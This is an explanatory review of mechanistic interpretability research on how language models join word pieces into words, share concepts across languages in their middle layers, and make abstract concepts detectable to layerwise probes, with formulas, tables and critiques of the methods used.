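A model with *learned absolute* positions, such as GPT-2, adds a trained vector for each token's position to that token's embedding. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama uses, rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position before attention compares them, so the difference in rotation between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, reduces attention scores in proportion to distance. The table shows how much of the gap the patch closed after layer 1 for two-token words, and the first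 layer at which it closed 80% of it for words of two, three and four tokens.

| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% closed, 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 52–83% | layers 1–3 | layers 2–5 | layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | layer 5 | layer 10 | layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 2–26% | layers 5–10 | layers 8–14 | layers 11–17 |

The paper summarizes this as 1 to 5 layers for RoPE models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. The two groups overlap in width, depth, parameter count, tokenizer and training text. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B are close to a controlled comparison because they share a tokenizer, a training corpus and an activation function. GPT-J, which uses RoPE, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

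Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token directly, while a model with learned positions first has to work out which token that is from two absolute positions, but they say they haven't tested this. Results from twelve existing models can show only that the pattern holds among them. Establishing the cause would require training the same model several times, changing only the position encoding.

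Whatever the cause, the result limits general claims about "early layers". Joining a four-token word takes until layer 17 of 48 in GPT2-XL, but only until layer 5 of 32 in Llama-2-7B.

### What the weights of GPT-2 show

GPT-2's attention weights are relevant to that explanation because they show what a model with learned positions can do in its first layer. Kamoda and colleagues derived this from the parameters of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. In their analysis, one term in a larger sum concerns which tokens belong together.

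Write e for a token's embedding, p for its position vector, σ for the normalising factor and W for the head's matrix. The full score from the current position i to an earlier position j also includes a contribution from j alone, through a vector b:

score(i, j) = (e(i) + p(i)) W (e(j) + p(j)) / (σ(i)σ(j)) + b · (e(j) + p(j)) / σ(j)

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

- e(i) W e(j): how well the two tokens go together
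- p(i) W p(j): how well the two positions go together
- e(i) W p(j) and p(i) W e(j): a token matched with a position
- b · e(j): a general preference for certain tokens
- b · p(j): a general preference for certain positions

No later layer of GPT-2 allows such a clean separation, because by then each state already mixes information from several tokens.

The last term rises almost steadily with j, and j can't be later than i, so the term is largest for the nearest positions. The second term oscillates but also peaks near the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and converted the sum into attention weights, the oscillation almost vanished and a strong preference for nearby tokens remained. They then ran ordinary web text through the model and looked at position 500. The head best at matching tokens behaved as predicted. Another head mostly attended to the current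 position, because its token term is larger for identical tokens and outweighs the other terms.

The best matching head has a general preference for rare tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68). This would help join word pieces if the fragments of unusual words are rare, but the paper doesn't test that.

Although GPT-2's first layer favours the right tokens, patching the state after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap in GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL. These results are compatible if first-layer attention delivers a little of the information and later layers the rest. Consistent with this, Busigin and Pinter found that the first piece's position stays important until layers 5 to 8 in models with learned positions. A preference for nearby tokens is also less precise than selecting the one immediately before. The comparison is across models of different sizes, however, and weights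 that favour the right token don't show that the layer does much of the joining.

Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a single-token word needs no joining, so a model should have some way to turn this attention off. They didn't find one in the weights.

### Lookup or composition

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's step as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter conclude instead that the MLP composes the word continuously, because the effect changed smoothly when they multiplied the MLP's output by different factors.

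The test can't support that conclusion, because the scaling takes place after the MLP has done its work. If m is the MLP's output and λ the scaling factor, the state becomes

h + λm

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the state moves in a straight line towards h + m, whether m is a blend of two pieces or a vector stored for that one word, since either kind of vector can be scaled. Both accounts therefore predict a smooth response unless a later layer has a sharp threshold, and a jump at such a threshold wouldn't show how the MLP produced m either.

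Varying the MLP's input would be more informative. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes a related experiment on the whole network, which mixed the states of two prompts in varying proportions after the first layer and measured the change in the output. Small changes usually made little difference, but at certain boundaries the output switched abruptly. A lookup could produce this pattern. However, the experiment compared whole prompts and included all the later layers, so the sharp boundaries may not come from an MLP that joins word pieces.

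Even a smooth response to a changing input would not rule out a lookup. A neuron could detect "poor" from two signals, p for "po" and q for "or", each between 0 and 1, and output max(0, p + q − 1). It would output 1 when both pieces are fully present and 0 when either is missing, as a lookup entry should. But if q stays at 1 while p fades from 1 to 0, the output equals p, so it falls in a straight line.

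The two accounts also differ less than the dispute suggests. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), a standard reference for lookup in MLPs, treats a layer's output as a weighted sum of stored vectors. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual entry's top prediction. This kind of retrieval therefore already involves a good deal of composition. A model may also form a word and add its associations in the same step. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes how a neuron that responds to "Eiffel" plus "Tower" could also add the information that the text is about Paris.

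The test words provide a better argument against strict lookup. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer turns "shown" into one token, so the model will hardly ever have received it as "sh" followed by "own" in training. It had almost no opportunity to store an entry for that pair, yet the split works almost perfectly. Any lookup must therefore use a key more general than an exact sequence of tokens, perhaps something like the spelling, which the model may represent similarly however the word is split.

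Models can cope even with words split into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in which every character was a separate token. At each layer, they looked for the original tokens among the five vocabulary entries that best matched the state at each character. In the best layer, they found about 96% of the original tokens in Gemma-2-9B, 56–71% in Llama-3.2-3B and 51–55% in Qwen2.5-7B. They found fewer when they blocked attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers. Blocking it from the early layers on also reduced the models' accuracy. As in Busigin and Pinter's twelve models, most of which are older, the joining depends on early attention within the word.

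A lookup table can do at least some of the work of joining tokens. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a module called Engram, which converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a large table and retrieves the vectors stored there. A gate compares these vectors with the model's current state and suppresses them if they don't fit. When the researchers tried a single module at each depth of a 12-layer model, it helped most at layer 2, where it lowered the prediction error on held-out text from 1.808 to 1.770, and helped less in deeper layers. In a 27-billion-parameter version, the gate opened at the end of phrases like "Alexander the Great". That version's states for names at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a comparable model without the module.

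*Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the design has since been used in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15. The design's success is good evidence that ordinary models use their early layers to produce something a table can supply. It doesn't show that their MLPs work like tables, since a table can store the results of any computation. Ordinary models seem unlikely to look up exact token pairs, but the evidence here doesn't distinguish a more flexible lookup from continuous composition.

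### Predicting which words will form

If joining happens this early, the early state should indicate whether it has worked. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a very simple probe. They averaged the layer 2 states of the splits with the highest canonicity, did the same for those with the lowest, and took the direction from the second average to the first:

d = (mean of successes − mean of failures) / (length of that difference)

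The score of a new split is how far its state lies along d. Accuracy is measured with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The probe reached 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words within Wikipedia sentences. When it used the direction found from isolated words, it still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

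These figures overstate how well the probe would work on an arbitrary word, because the researchers used only the top and bottom fifths. It's also unclear what the probe detects. The training and test data shared no words, but they could share last pieces. A final "n" or "r" may fail often simply because it begins so many other words, and a probe could learn that without detecting whether the pieces have been combined. The probe could still be useful for flagging words that the model is likely to misread, but it provides less evidence about the mechanism than the patching does.

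### Words with no token of their own

The main limitation of these experiments is that every test word also exists as a single token. Canonicity requires a whole-word state to compare with, and rare words, technical terms and names that are always split into pieces don't have one. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge this limitation, which excludes the words for which joining matters most. Training may also have taught the model to map other spellings of a test word onto its single-token embedding, which it can't do for "unhappiness" because that word has no single token.

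Low canonicity doesn't prove that the model failed to form the word, either, because the model could represent it in a different way that later layers can still use. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest this may happen. When given separate characters, Qwen lost only 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, although they found barely half of the original tokens in its states. Llama lost 31 to 36 points, although they found somewhat more of the original tokens in its states.

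*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives some evidence on words that naturally have several tokens. It reports that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B join the pieces of such a word at its last piece, between layers 2 and 6, and that the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 build the word. Busigin and Pinter found something similar in RoPE models, and both of these models use RoPE. This is a side result in a paper mainly about extending how much text the two models can use, and it doesn't cover names whose meaning depends on several whole words.

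Names of several words may well take longer to join. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from the original Patchscopes work, in which a second run of the model describes the model's state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". It described a country in the United Kingdom when given states from layers 1 and 2, a royal title with layer 4, and Diana only with layer 6. The example suggests that the name forms in stages, but the second run may have done some of the joining. A patching test for such names would need a different measure of success, such as whether the model can still answer a question about the person.

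## The same concept in different languages

After a model joins "sh" and "own" into "shown", the result may still represent only that English word. Translation helps to separate a word from its meaning. "Small" and "petit" share no tokens or spelling, so an internal state that represents both isn't tied to either token, which makes it a better candidate for a concept than a state that only identifies a word.

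A shared state could also arise if the model translates "petit" into English internally, works with the English word and translates the result back. The debate about this possibility started with an experiment on Llama-2 that at first seemed to confirm it.

### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied all three sizes of Llama-2. English makes up 89.7% of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13%. In their main task, the prompt lists four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate with the token 花. In a second task the model repeats a Chinese word, and in a third it fills a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, so that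 they could apply the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and compare the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation at each layer.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, the English word was more probable in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word was more probable from layer 71. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because its training could have hidden an English stage.

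The logit lens only compares the state with each token's vector in the output matrix, so its results don't establish that Llama-2 works in English. The English word ranks higher whenever the state matches the vector for "flower" better than the vector for 花, even if the state doesn't represent the English word as such. The lens also can't detect any part of the state at right angles to all the output vectors, because that part adds nothing to any token's score. To estimate the size of that part, Wendler and colleagues measured how well the state aligns with the output vectors, on a scale where an average token's own vector would measure 100%. Alignment was about 20% in the middle layers and rose to about 30% only when the Chinese word became more probable than the English one.

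The researchers therefore prefer a second interpretation, in which the middle layers work in a "concept space" that belongs to no language but lies closer to English than to other languages, because the model saw so much English in training. The alignment scores are consistent with such a space but don't prove that it exists. The part of the state that the lens misses could hold context or other information instead of concepts, and the researchers say they understand little of its structure.

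Llama-2's vocabulary explains some of the English that the lens shows. Only 13% of the Russian test words, 43% of the German and 55% of the French are single tokens, so the lens often can't show a whole word in these languages. The Chinese test words are all single tokens, and when the model repeated them, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. But the English stage also appeared in translation with Chinese words, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

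### Changing the language and the concept separately

The lens shows which words a state resembles. To find out what later layers do with the state, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, turned to activation patching. (Dumas worked with all four authors of the earlier paper, so this is a follow-up and not an independent check.)

They gave Llama-2-7B pairs of translation prompts. For example, the source prompt asks for "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the source prompt into the same position of the target prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs, the favoured answer depended on the layer:

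| Layer of the patch | Favoured answer | What the copied state brought with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | the output language and the concept |

A patch at layers 12 to 16 changes the output language but not the concept, which reaches the last position between about layers 16 and 20. In the lens readings, English words appear at roughly the same depth as the concept. By then the state already specifies another output language, so the English words don't appear merely because the output language is still undetermined.

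The order holds only for the last position and this task. The word's meaning may be available at the word itself in much earlier layers, and attention may copy it to the last position only in later layers. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

To change the concept but keep the output language, Dumas and colleagues patched at the word to be translated. They replaced the states at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with those at the last token of the German word for "book", from a chosen layer to the top of the model. The model then answered "book" in Chinese, as long as the replacement began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the prompt's last position no longer took information from that word.

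### Averaging a concept over several languages

This result still allows two accounts. The model may represent the concept independently of the language, or it may have a specifically German representation of "book" and a separate way of translating from German into Chinese. To compare the accounts, write the state for concept C in language l as

state(C, l) = z(C) + z(l) + d(C, l)

Here z(C) is the same in every language, z(l) is the same for every word of a language, and d(C, l) is specific to this concept in this language. The first two terms come from Dumas and colleagues, and the third is added here to make the alternatives easier to compare. d is close to zero if concept and language are independent, and is the largest term if they are inseparable.

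Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Using the average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging preserves z(C), which the prompts share, but if d dominated, performance should have fallen, because the average would mix five different representations and match no translation route. The probability also rose in five other models, including Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

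Including Chinese among the input languages weakens the result. It was also the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted averaged states into a prompt for a word's definition. For English and French, they avoided the earlier problem by leaving the language of the definition out of the average. The definitions matched reference definitions about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when it received the word normally. Averaged states did slightly better than states from a single language.

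These experiments can't show how early the common representation forms. The replacement ran from the chosen layer through the last layer, so even when it began at layer 0, the model could rely on the averaged states around layer 15 without using the earlier ones. Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple concepts, not words that lack a close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

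### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a concept through more of the computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, a map of which features raised or lowered which later features and outputs.

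The three graphs have the same overall structure. Features for small size, for antonyms and for "say large" respond in many languages. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and these determine whether the answer is "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the minor ones.

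Three interventions on the model itself tested these roles:

- **Operation.** Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** Replacing the small-size features with heat features from an English prompt about "hot" produced an opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- **Language.** Replacing the early language features at the last position changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

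The language features are in the first few layers and the antonym features are in the middle layers, which resembles the order that Dumas and colleagues found at the last position. The size features, however, appear early, at the word "small" itself, so a representation of a common word that works across languages can form before the middle layers. In the French graph, "contraire" (opposite) consists of several tokens, which the model joins before the multilingual features respond. This fits the sequence from fragments to word to concept within one prompt.

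The synonym intervention needed six times the features' normal activation, which is far outside the model's usual range. And since Lindsey and colleagues learned something useful from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, one successful example can't show how common such sharing is. They therefore also compared translated paragraphs on many topics. For each layer and pair of languages, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, and computed

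overlap = number active in both / number active in either

If 300 features respond to an English paragraph, 300 respond to its French version, and 200 respond to both, the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline.

The overlap in features between languages was highest in the middle layers, while features near the start and end were highly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that more capable models rely more on shared features.

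However, the multilingual "say large" features often acted more strongly on the English answer than on the others, and answers in other languages depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. This conclusion is close to the second interpretation of the Llama-2 results, though it comes from a different model and method.

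### Models trained without English

If models worked internally in English, a model trained without English should lack the shared middle layers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and compared it with models whose training text was between 20% and 90% English. All the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

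To measure sharing, they rewrote the computation of the MLPs in terms of sparse features and counted how often each feature was active in each language. If p(l) is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language l, its multilingual score is

H = −[sum of p(l) log p(l)] / log(number of languages)

A feature active in only one of the five languages scores 0, one split evenly between two scores 0.43, and one active equally often in all five scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6.

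The score does not measure meaning, so a feature that responds to commas in every language would also score near 1. The attribution graphs provide some of the missing evidence about meaning, since they contain multilingual clusters in the middle layers for prompts about the four seasons, the days of the week and opposites. Together, the two results make the strict version of the English pivot very unlikely as a general account of how models handle several languages.

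The shared representation can still be biased towards a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues report that Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found a consistent bias towards English-like representations whatever the input language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) report that Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese was the main internal language in a Chinese version of Llama. The bias seems to come from a language's dominance in the training data rather than from anything specific to English.

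A model's depth and training data both seem to affect how much it shares between languages, so Harrasse and colleagues' claim that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture is too strong. Their own 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, with no rise in the middle. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared activity on parallel English and Mandarin sentences and found that the amount of sharing depended heavily on a model's training.

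Tokenization affects the layer at which languages begin to share representations. Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic words often broke into small fragments, even with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, and that the layers up to layer 3 reassembled them. When words were not split, features in layer 0 sometimes already linked equivalent words in different languages. The order, first the word and then its meaning, is therefore more stable than the layer at which either appears.

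### Language-specific information in the middle layers

Martins and Dunn challenge this account most directly. They looked for signs of a sentence's language throughout Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through it in Spanish, Portuguese and French, averaged the states over each sentence's tokens, and compared the result with the average for each language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A classifier trained to distinguish about 200 languages had an F-score of 0.91 in the first layer (1 is perfect) and at least 0.88 in later ones.

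This rules out the idea that middle layers discard the language of the text. It doesn't count against a shared concept, because the formula above predicts the same clusters. Suppose that d is zero, so that a sentence with content S has the state z(S) + z(l), and let m be the average content of all sentences. The average for language l is then m + z(l). A sentence differs from the average for its own language and from the average for another language l′ by

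own language: z(S) − m

other language: z(S) − m + z(l) − z(l′)

If the language parts are at right angles to the content, the second difference is always longer. Sentences would then cluster by language even though their content had exactly the same representation in every language. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out language-independent concepts. Every layer should also contain some language information, because the skip connections carry forward the embeddings of Spanish or French tokens, and averaging over the sentence includes them all.

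Some features in the middle layers are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 such features among about two million SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. By contrast, Harrasse and colleagues found that sharing in the same model is low in the early layers, then rises and falls. The results may differ because Harrasse and colleagues gave more weight to features that are active often, while the SAE result is a count of features. The pattern "language-specific, then shared, then language-specific" describes averages, and each layer contains both kinds of feature.

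### One concept or several aligned ones

For common words and simple relations, models probably use one shared component in the middle layers and combine it with separate information about the language. The evidence for this is good, but it doesn't fully rule out the possibility that each language has its own representation, closely aligned with the others. In the formula, d would be negligible if the component is shared, and small but not negligible if the representations are only aligned.

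Averaging can't show whether the states for a concept in different languages coincide or are only close together. If the states for "book" in five languages are close together, their average is close to all of them, and the model can use it whether or not they coincide. The improvement from averaging across languages even suggests that the states differ. Performance didn't improve when Dumas and colleagues averaged over several prompts in the same pair of languages, so whatever the cross-language average removed must vary between languages. It could be the general language part z(l) or d, for instance a second meaning that a word has in only one language.

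The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that languages share features. Lindsey and colleagues found that swapping in synonym features from an English prompt took effect at about four times normal activation in all three languages. If French had its own, slightly different synonym features, the swap should have needed higher activation in French than in English. But activation that high may work despite a small mismatch. The feature dictionary may also exaggerate the overlap, because training for sparsity favors using a single feature for two nearly parallel directions.

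Unequal performance across languages doesn't rule out a shared concept, because the model still has to get from the word to the concept and from the concept to an answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a multi-step factual question in English and fail on the same question in another language. When Harrasse and colleagues trained their model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the late layers, which suggests that the step from concept to answer was the weaker one.

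A sharper test would remove a concept from a model using only English text, then measure whether the model loses it equally in French and Chinese. Equal losses would suggest one shared representation, while a loss mainly in English would suggest separate ones.

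## Probing each layer: when abstract concepts become detectable

"Book" and "small" are convenient concepts to test because each corresponds to a word that researchers can look for or replace. Sarcasm is harder to test because it depends on a whole sentence, and no single token stands for it. Researchers mostly look for concepts like this by training a linear probe at each layer to distinguish texts that have the property from texts that lack it.

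### From a curve to a location

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) gives a standard version of the method. The probe for layer l takes the state h(l) at a text's last token and converts it into a probability for each label:

p(l) = softmax(W(l) h(l) + b(l))

Each layer's probe has its own W(l) and b(l), which are trained while the model stays fixed. Plotting each probe's accuracy on unseen texts against depth shows how easy the concept is to detect at each layer.

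*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) condenses such curves into a few numbers. One is the peak depth, which is the layer with the highest accuracy. Another is the centre of mass, an average of the layer numbers weighted by the accuracy a(l):

centre of mass = [sum of l · a(l)] / [sum of a(l)]

The peak layer and the centre of mass can differ. Suppose five layers, numbered 0 to 4, have the invented accuracies 0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The peak is at layer 1, but the centre of mass is 6.1/3.2, or about 1.9. On a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, yet the layers at that level still shift the average towards the middle of the network.

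The peak, the layer with the greatest separation between the two groups of texts, is the more common summary, partly because anyone who wants to monitor or suppress a concept has to choose a layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes the peak as the usual choice. This makes it easy to treat the peak as the place where the concept "is". Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), argues that this confuses where a model stores a concept with where a probe can best recover it.

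### Concept depth

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used probing curves to test whether models need deeper layers for more complex concepts. The nine models studied came from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 18 to 40 layers.

Each of the nine datasets consists of questions with two possible answers. Three are about facts, such as whether the city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic. Four are about emotion or tone. In two of these, the question is whether a film review is positive; in the others, it is whether a headline is sarcastic or whether a tweet is hate speech. The last two datasets require inference. StrategyQA contains questions such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a particular war. In Coinflip, people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the question is whether it still shows heads.

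The table shows the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on Gemma-7B, a model with 28 layers. The last column shows how often, on average, three other models gave the right answer when the researchers asked them directly.

| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | Last layer | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (fact) | 59 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 92 |
| Counterfact (fact) | 50 | 70 | 84 | 81 | 73 | 71 |
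| CommonClaim (fact) | 74 | 72 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 65 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 73 | 90 | 93 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| STSA (film reviews) | 67 | 89 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Sarcasm | 72 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 86 | 66 |
| HateEval | 74 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 82 | 76 |
| StrategyQA (inference) | 52 | 62 | 66 | 73 | 60 | 70 |
| Coinflip (inference) | 69 | 61 | 77 | 88 | 57 | 59 |

Jin and colleagues sort the tasks into three groups. Models solve CommonClaim and HateEval in shallow layers. Cities, Sarcasm and the film reviews become solvable quite suddenly at intermediate layers, although in Gemma-7B most of the rise comes in the first quarter of the network. Counterfact and the two inference tasks need deeper layers, and accuracy on the latter two peaks around the middle of the network and then falls. The researchers use the term "concept depth" for the pattern that models acquire more complex concepts at deeper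 layers.

Part of the pattern follows from how the researchers defined difficulty. They rated a dataset as easy if probes reached high accuracy in the early or middle layers, so easy tasks were bound to be solvable early. Asking models directly provides a separate measure of difficulty, which the researchers report correlates with the probe results. The two measures don't always agree, since CommonClaim and Sarcasm were the second and third hardest datasets for the models asked directly but count as easy in the probing results.

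CommonClaim probably doesn't belong in the shallow group. In Gemma-7B, the probe's accuracy is already 74% at the first layer, but its F1 score is only 0.05. F1 is near zero when a probe misses almost all the positive examples, so the probe must have put nearly every statement in the larger class. By two-thirds of the way through the model, F1 has risen to 0.52, so the concept does become easier to detect with depth, even though accuracy has barely moved.

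A probe's accuracy can also fall while the layer still contains the information. In Llama-2-7B, the probe for one set of film reviews was 68% accurate at the first layer, 51% at a quarter of the depth and 85% at half. At a quarter of the depth, its AUROC was 0.91, so it still ranked most positive reviews above most negative ones, but its cut-off between the two was in the wrong place.

"Complex" may also be the wrong word for the difference between the tasks. The examples from Cities and Counterfact both test whether a statement gives a place's correct location, yet probes on Gemma-7B reached 95% on Cities at a quarter of the depth and only 70% on Counterfact. Perhaps Counterfact involves more obscure facts, which would make it harder for the model without making the concept of truth more abstract.

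The depth at which a probe can detect a concept depends on the input as well as the concept. When Jin and colleagues put "aaa" or "bbb" at random in front of film reviews and headlines, the accuracy of probes on Gemma-2B rose at later layers than it did without the prefixes, even though a meaningless prefix doesn't change whether a review is positive.

They also report that larger models in a family usually have higher peaks and level off earlier, with exceptions such as Qwen on Coinflip. The claim about peaks is easy to check against their curves, but the one about levelling off relies on a confusing formula. It takes the ratio between the accuracies of successive layers,

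β(l) = a(l) / a(l − 1)

and defines the "converging point" as the last layer at which β is within 0.03 of 1. On a curve that stays flat to the end, that's the last layer of the model, not the layer where the plateau begins.

### From single objects to analogies

Bogdan used short, plain texts and varied how many things a probe had to take into account. This makes his results easier to compare across layers than results from datasets that differ in subject, length and style. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers.

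For single objects, the model received texts such as "An apple", and classifiers predicted 20 properties, such as being edible, that people had associated with 300 objects. Accuracy was highest at layers 2 to 7. It was lower at the input to the first layer, even though "apple" is a single familiar word. Bogdan suggests that the embeddings may be better suited to syntax, or that the first layers are still joining the tokens of multi-token words.

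Relations between two items were easiest to detect at layers 8 to 12. In one experiment, people rated how likely an object was to appear in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm or a poker table in a prison, and the model's states predicted the ratings best at layer 11. In another, classifiers did best at layer 10 when determining whether an animal would eat a food, from texts such as "A leaf and a deer". Bogdan trained them on herbivores and tested them on carnivores, or the reverse. A classifier that relied only on whether the food was a plant would fail this test, because the right answer for each food changes with the animal.

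Analogies between four objects became detectable slightly later still, at layers 10 to 15. A valid example is "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". The hardest invalid version swaps the last two objects, so each half still contains a sensible pair and the mistake only shows when the halves are compared. The evidence for a separate analogy stage is weaker than the evidence that relations come after single objects, because the layer ranges overlap and there were only fifty analogies.

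After these peaks, accuracy usually declined, which Bogdan interprets as a sign that deeper layers process more global information. As with the fading of word fragments, the decline doesn't show that the model has discarded the earlier result.

The order in which single objects, relations and analogies become detectable also depends on which word's state the classifier uses. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the original text and used the state at the last word, the classifiers still performed above chance, but their best layers were deeper. The same filler in front of the text had almost no effect. Adding filler afterward doesn't make the relation between "church" and "organ" more abstract, so a likelier explanation is that attention needs more layers to carry the information to the last position. Dumas and colleagues found something similar in translation, where a concept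 reached the end of the prompt only around the middle layers.

The order does not hold in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Relations and analogies each peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33, with a clear dip in between, so a relation can't be assigned to a single layer in this model. The peaks were most distinct in the outputs of attention and the MLPs. The second peak lies 31–41% of the way through the 80 layers, close to the 29–43% at which relations peaked in the smaller model. It also coincided with the peak for texts followed by filler, whose accuracy had been rising during the dip. Bogdan suggests that abstraction may rise, fall and rise again, or that several hierarchies may run in parallel.

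### The Concept Allocation Zone

Henry's answer to multiple peaks is to describe the whole curve instead of choosing one layer. The method doesn't need a trained probe. Take a set of texts that express a concept, A, and a set that don't, B. At each layer, separation is the distance between the average states of the two sets, divided by how spread out the states are within each set:

S(l) = |mean of A − mean of B| / √(½ (V(A) + V(B)))

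V, the total variance of a set, is the sum of the variances of its states along each dimension. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Layer | Distance between means | Average of V(A) and V(B) | Spread (square root) | Separation S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 10 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| 15 | 12 | 225 | 15 | 12/15 = 0.8 |
| 25 | 20 | 1,600 | 40 | 20/40 = 0.5 |

The averages are furthest apart at layer 25, but separation is greatest at layer 15, because the texts within each set differ much more from one another at layer 25. Correcting for this variation matters in a network whose running vector grows with depth.

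Henry acknowledges a weakness in the measure, which is that variance in any direction counts towards the spread, even if it has nothing to do with the concept. Two sets could be perfectly separable along one direction and still have a low S because they vary widely along the others. A good classifier can therefore do better at one layer than at another with the same S.

Henry then divides the curve at its low points. Each resulting stretch of layers, with a peak inside it, is a Concept Allocation Zone, or region. Three further measurements describe what happens within it:

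- Coherence is the share of the variance in all the states, from A and B together, that lies along the single direction of greatest variance.
- Velocity is the change in S from one layer to the next, after smoothing.
- Directional stability is the cosine similarity between the direction from B to A at one layer and the same direction at the previous layer.

A region's score combines its peak's height above the surrounding low points, its coherence and its width:

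score = (height / average S) × (1 + coherence at peak / average coherence) × √(width / number of layers)

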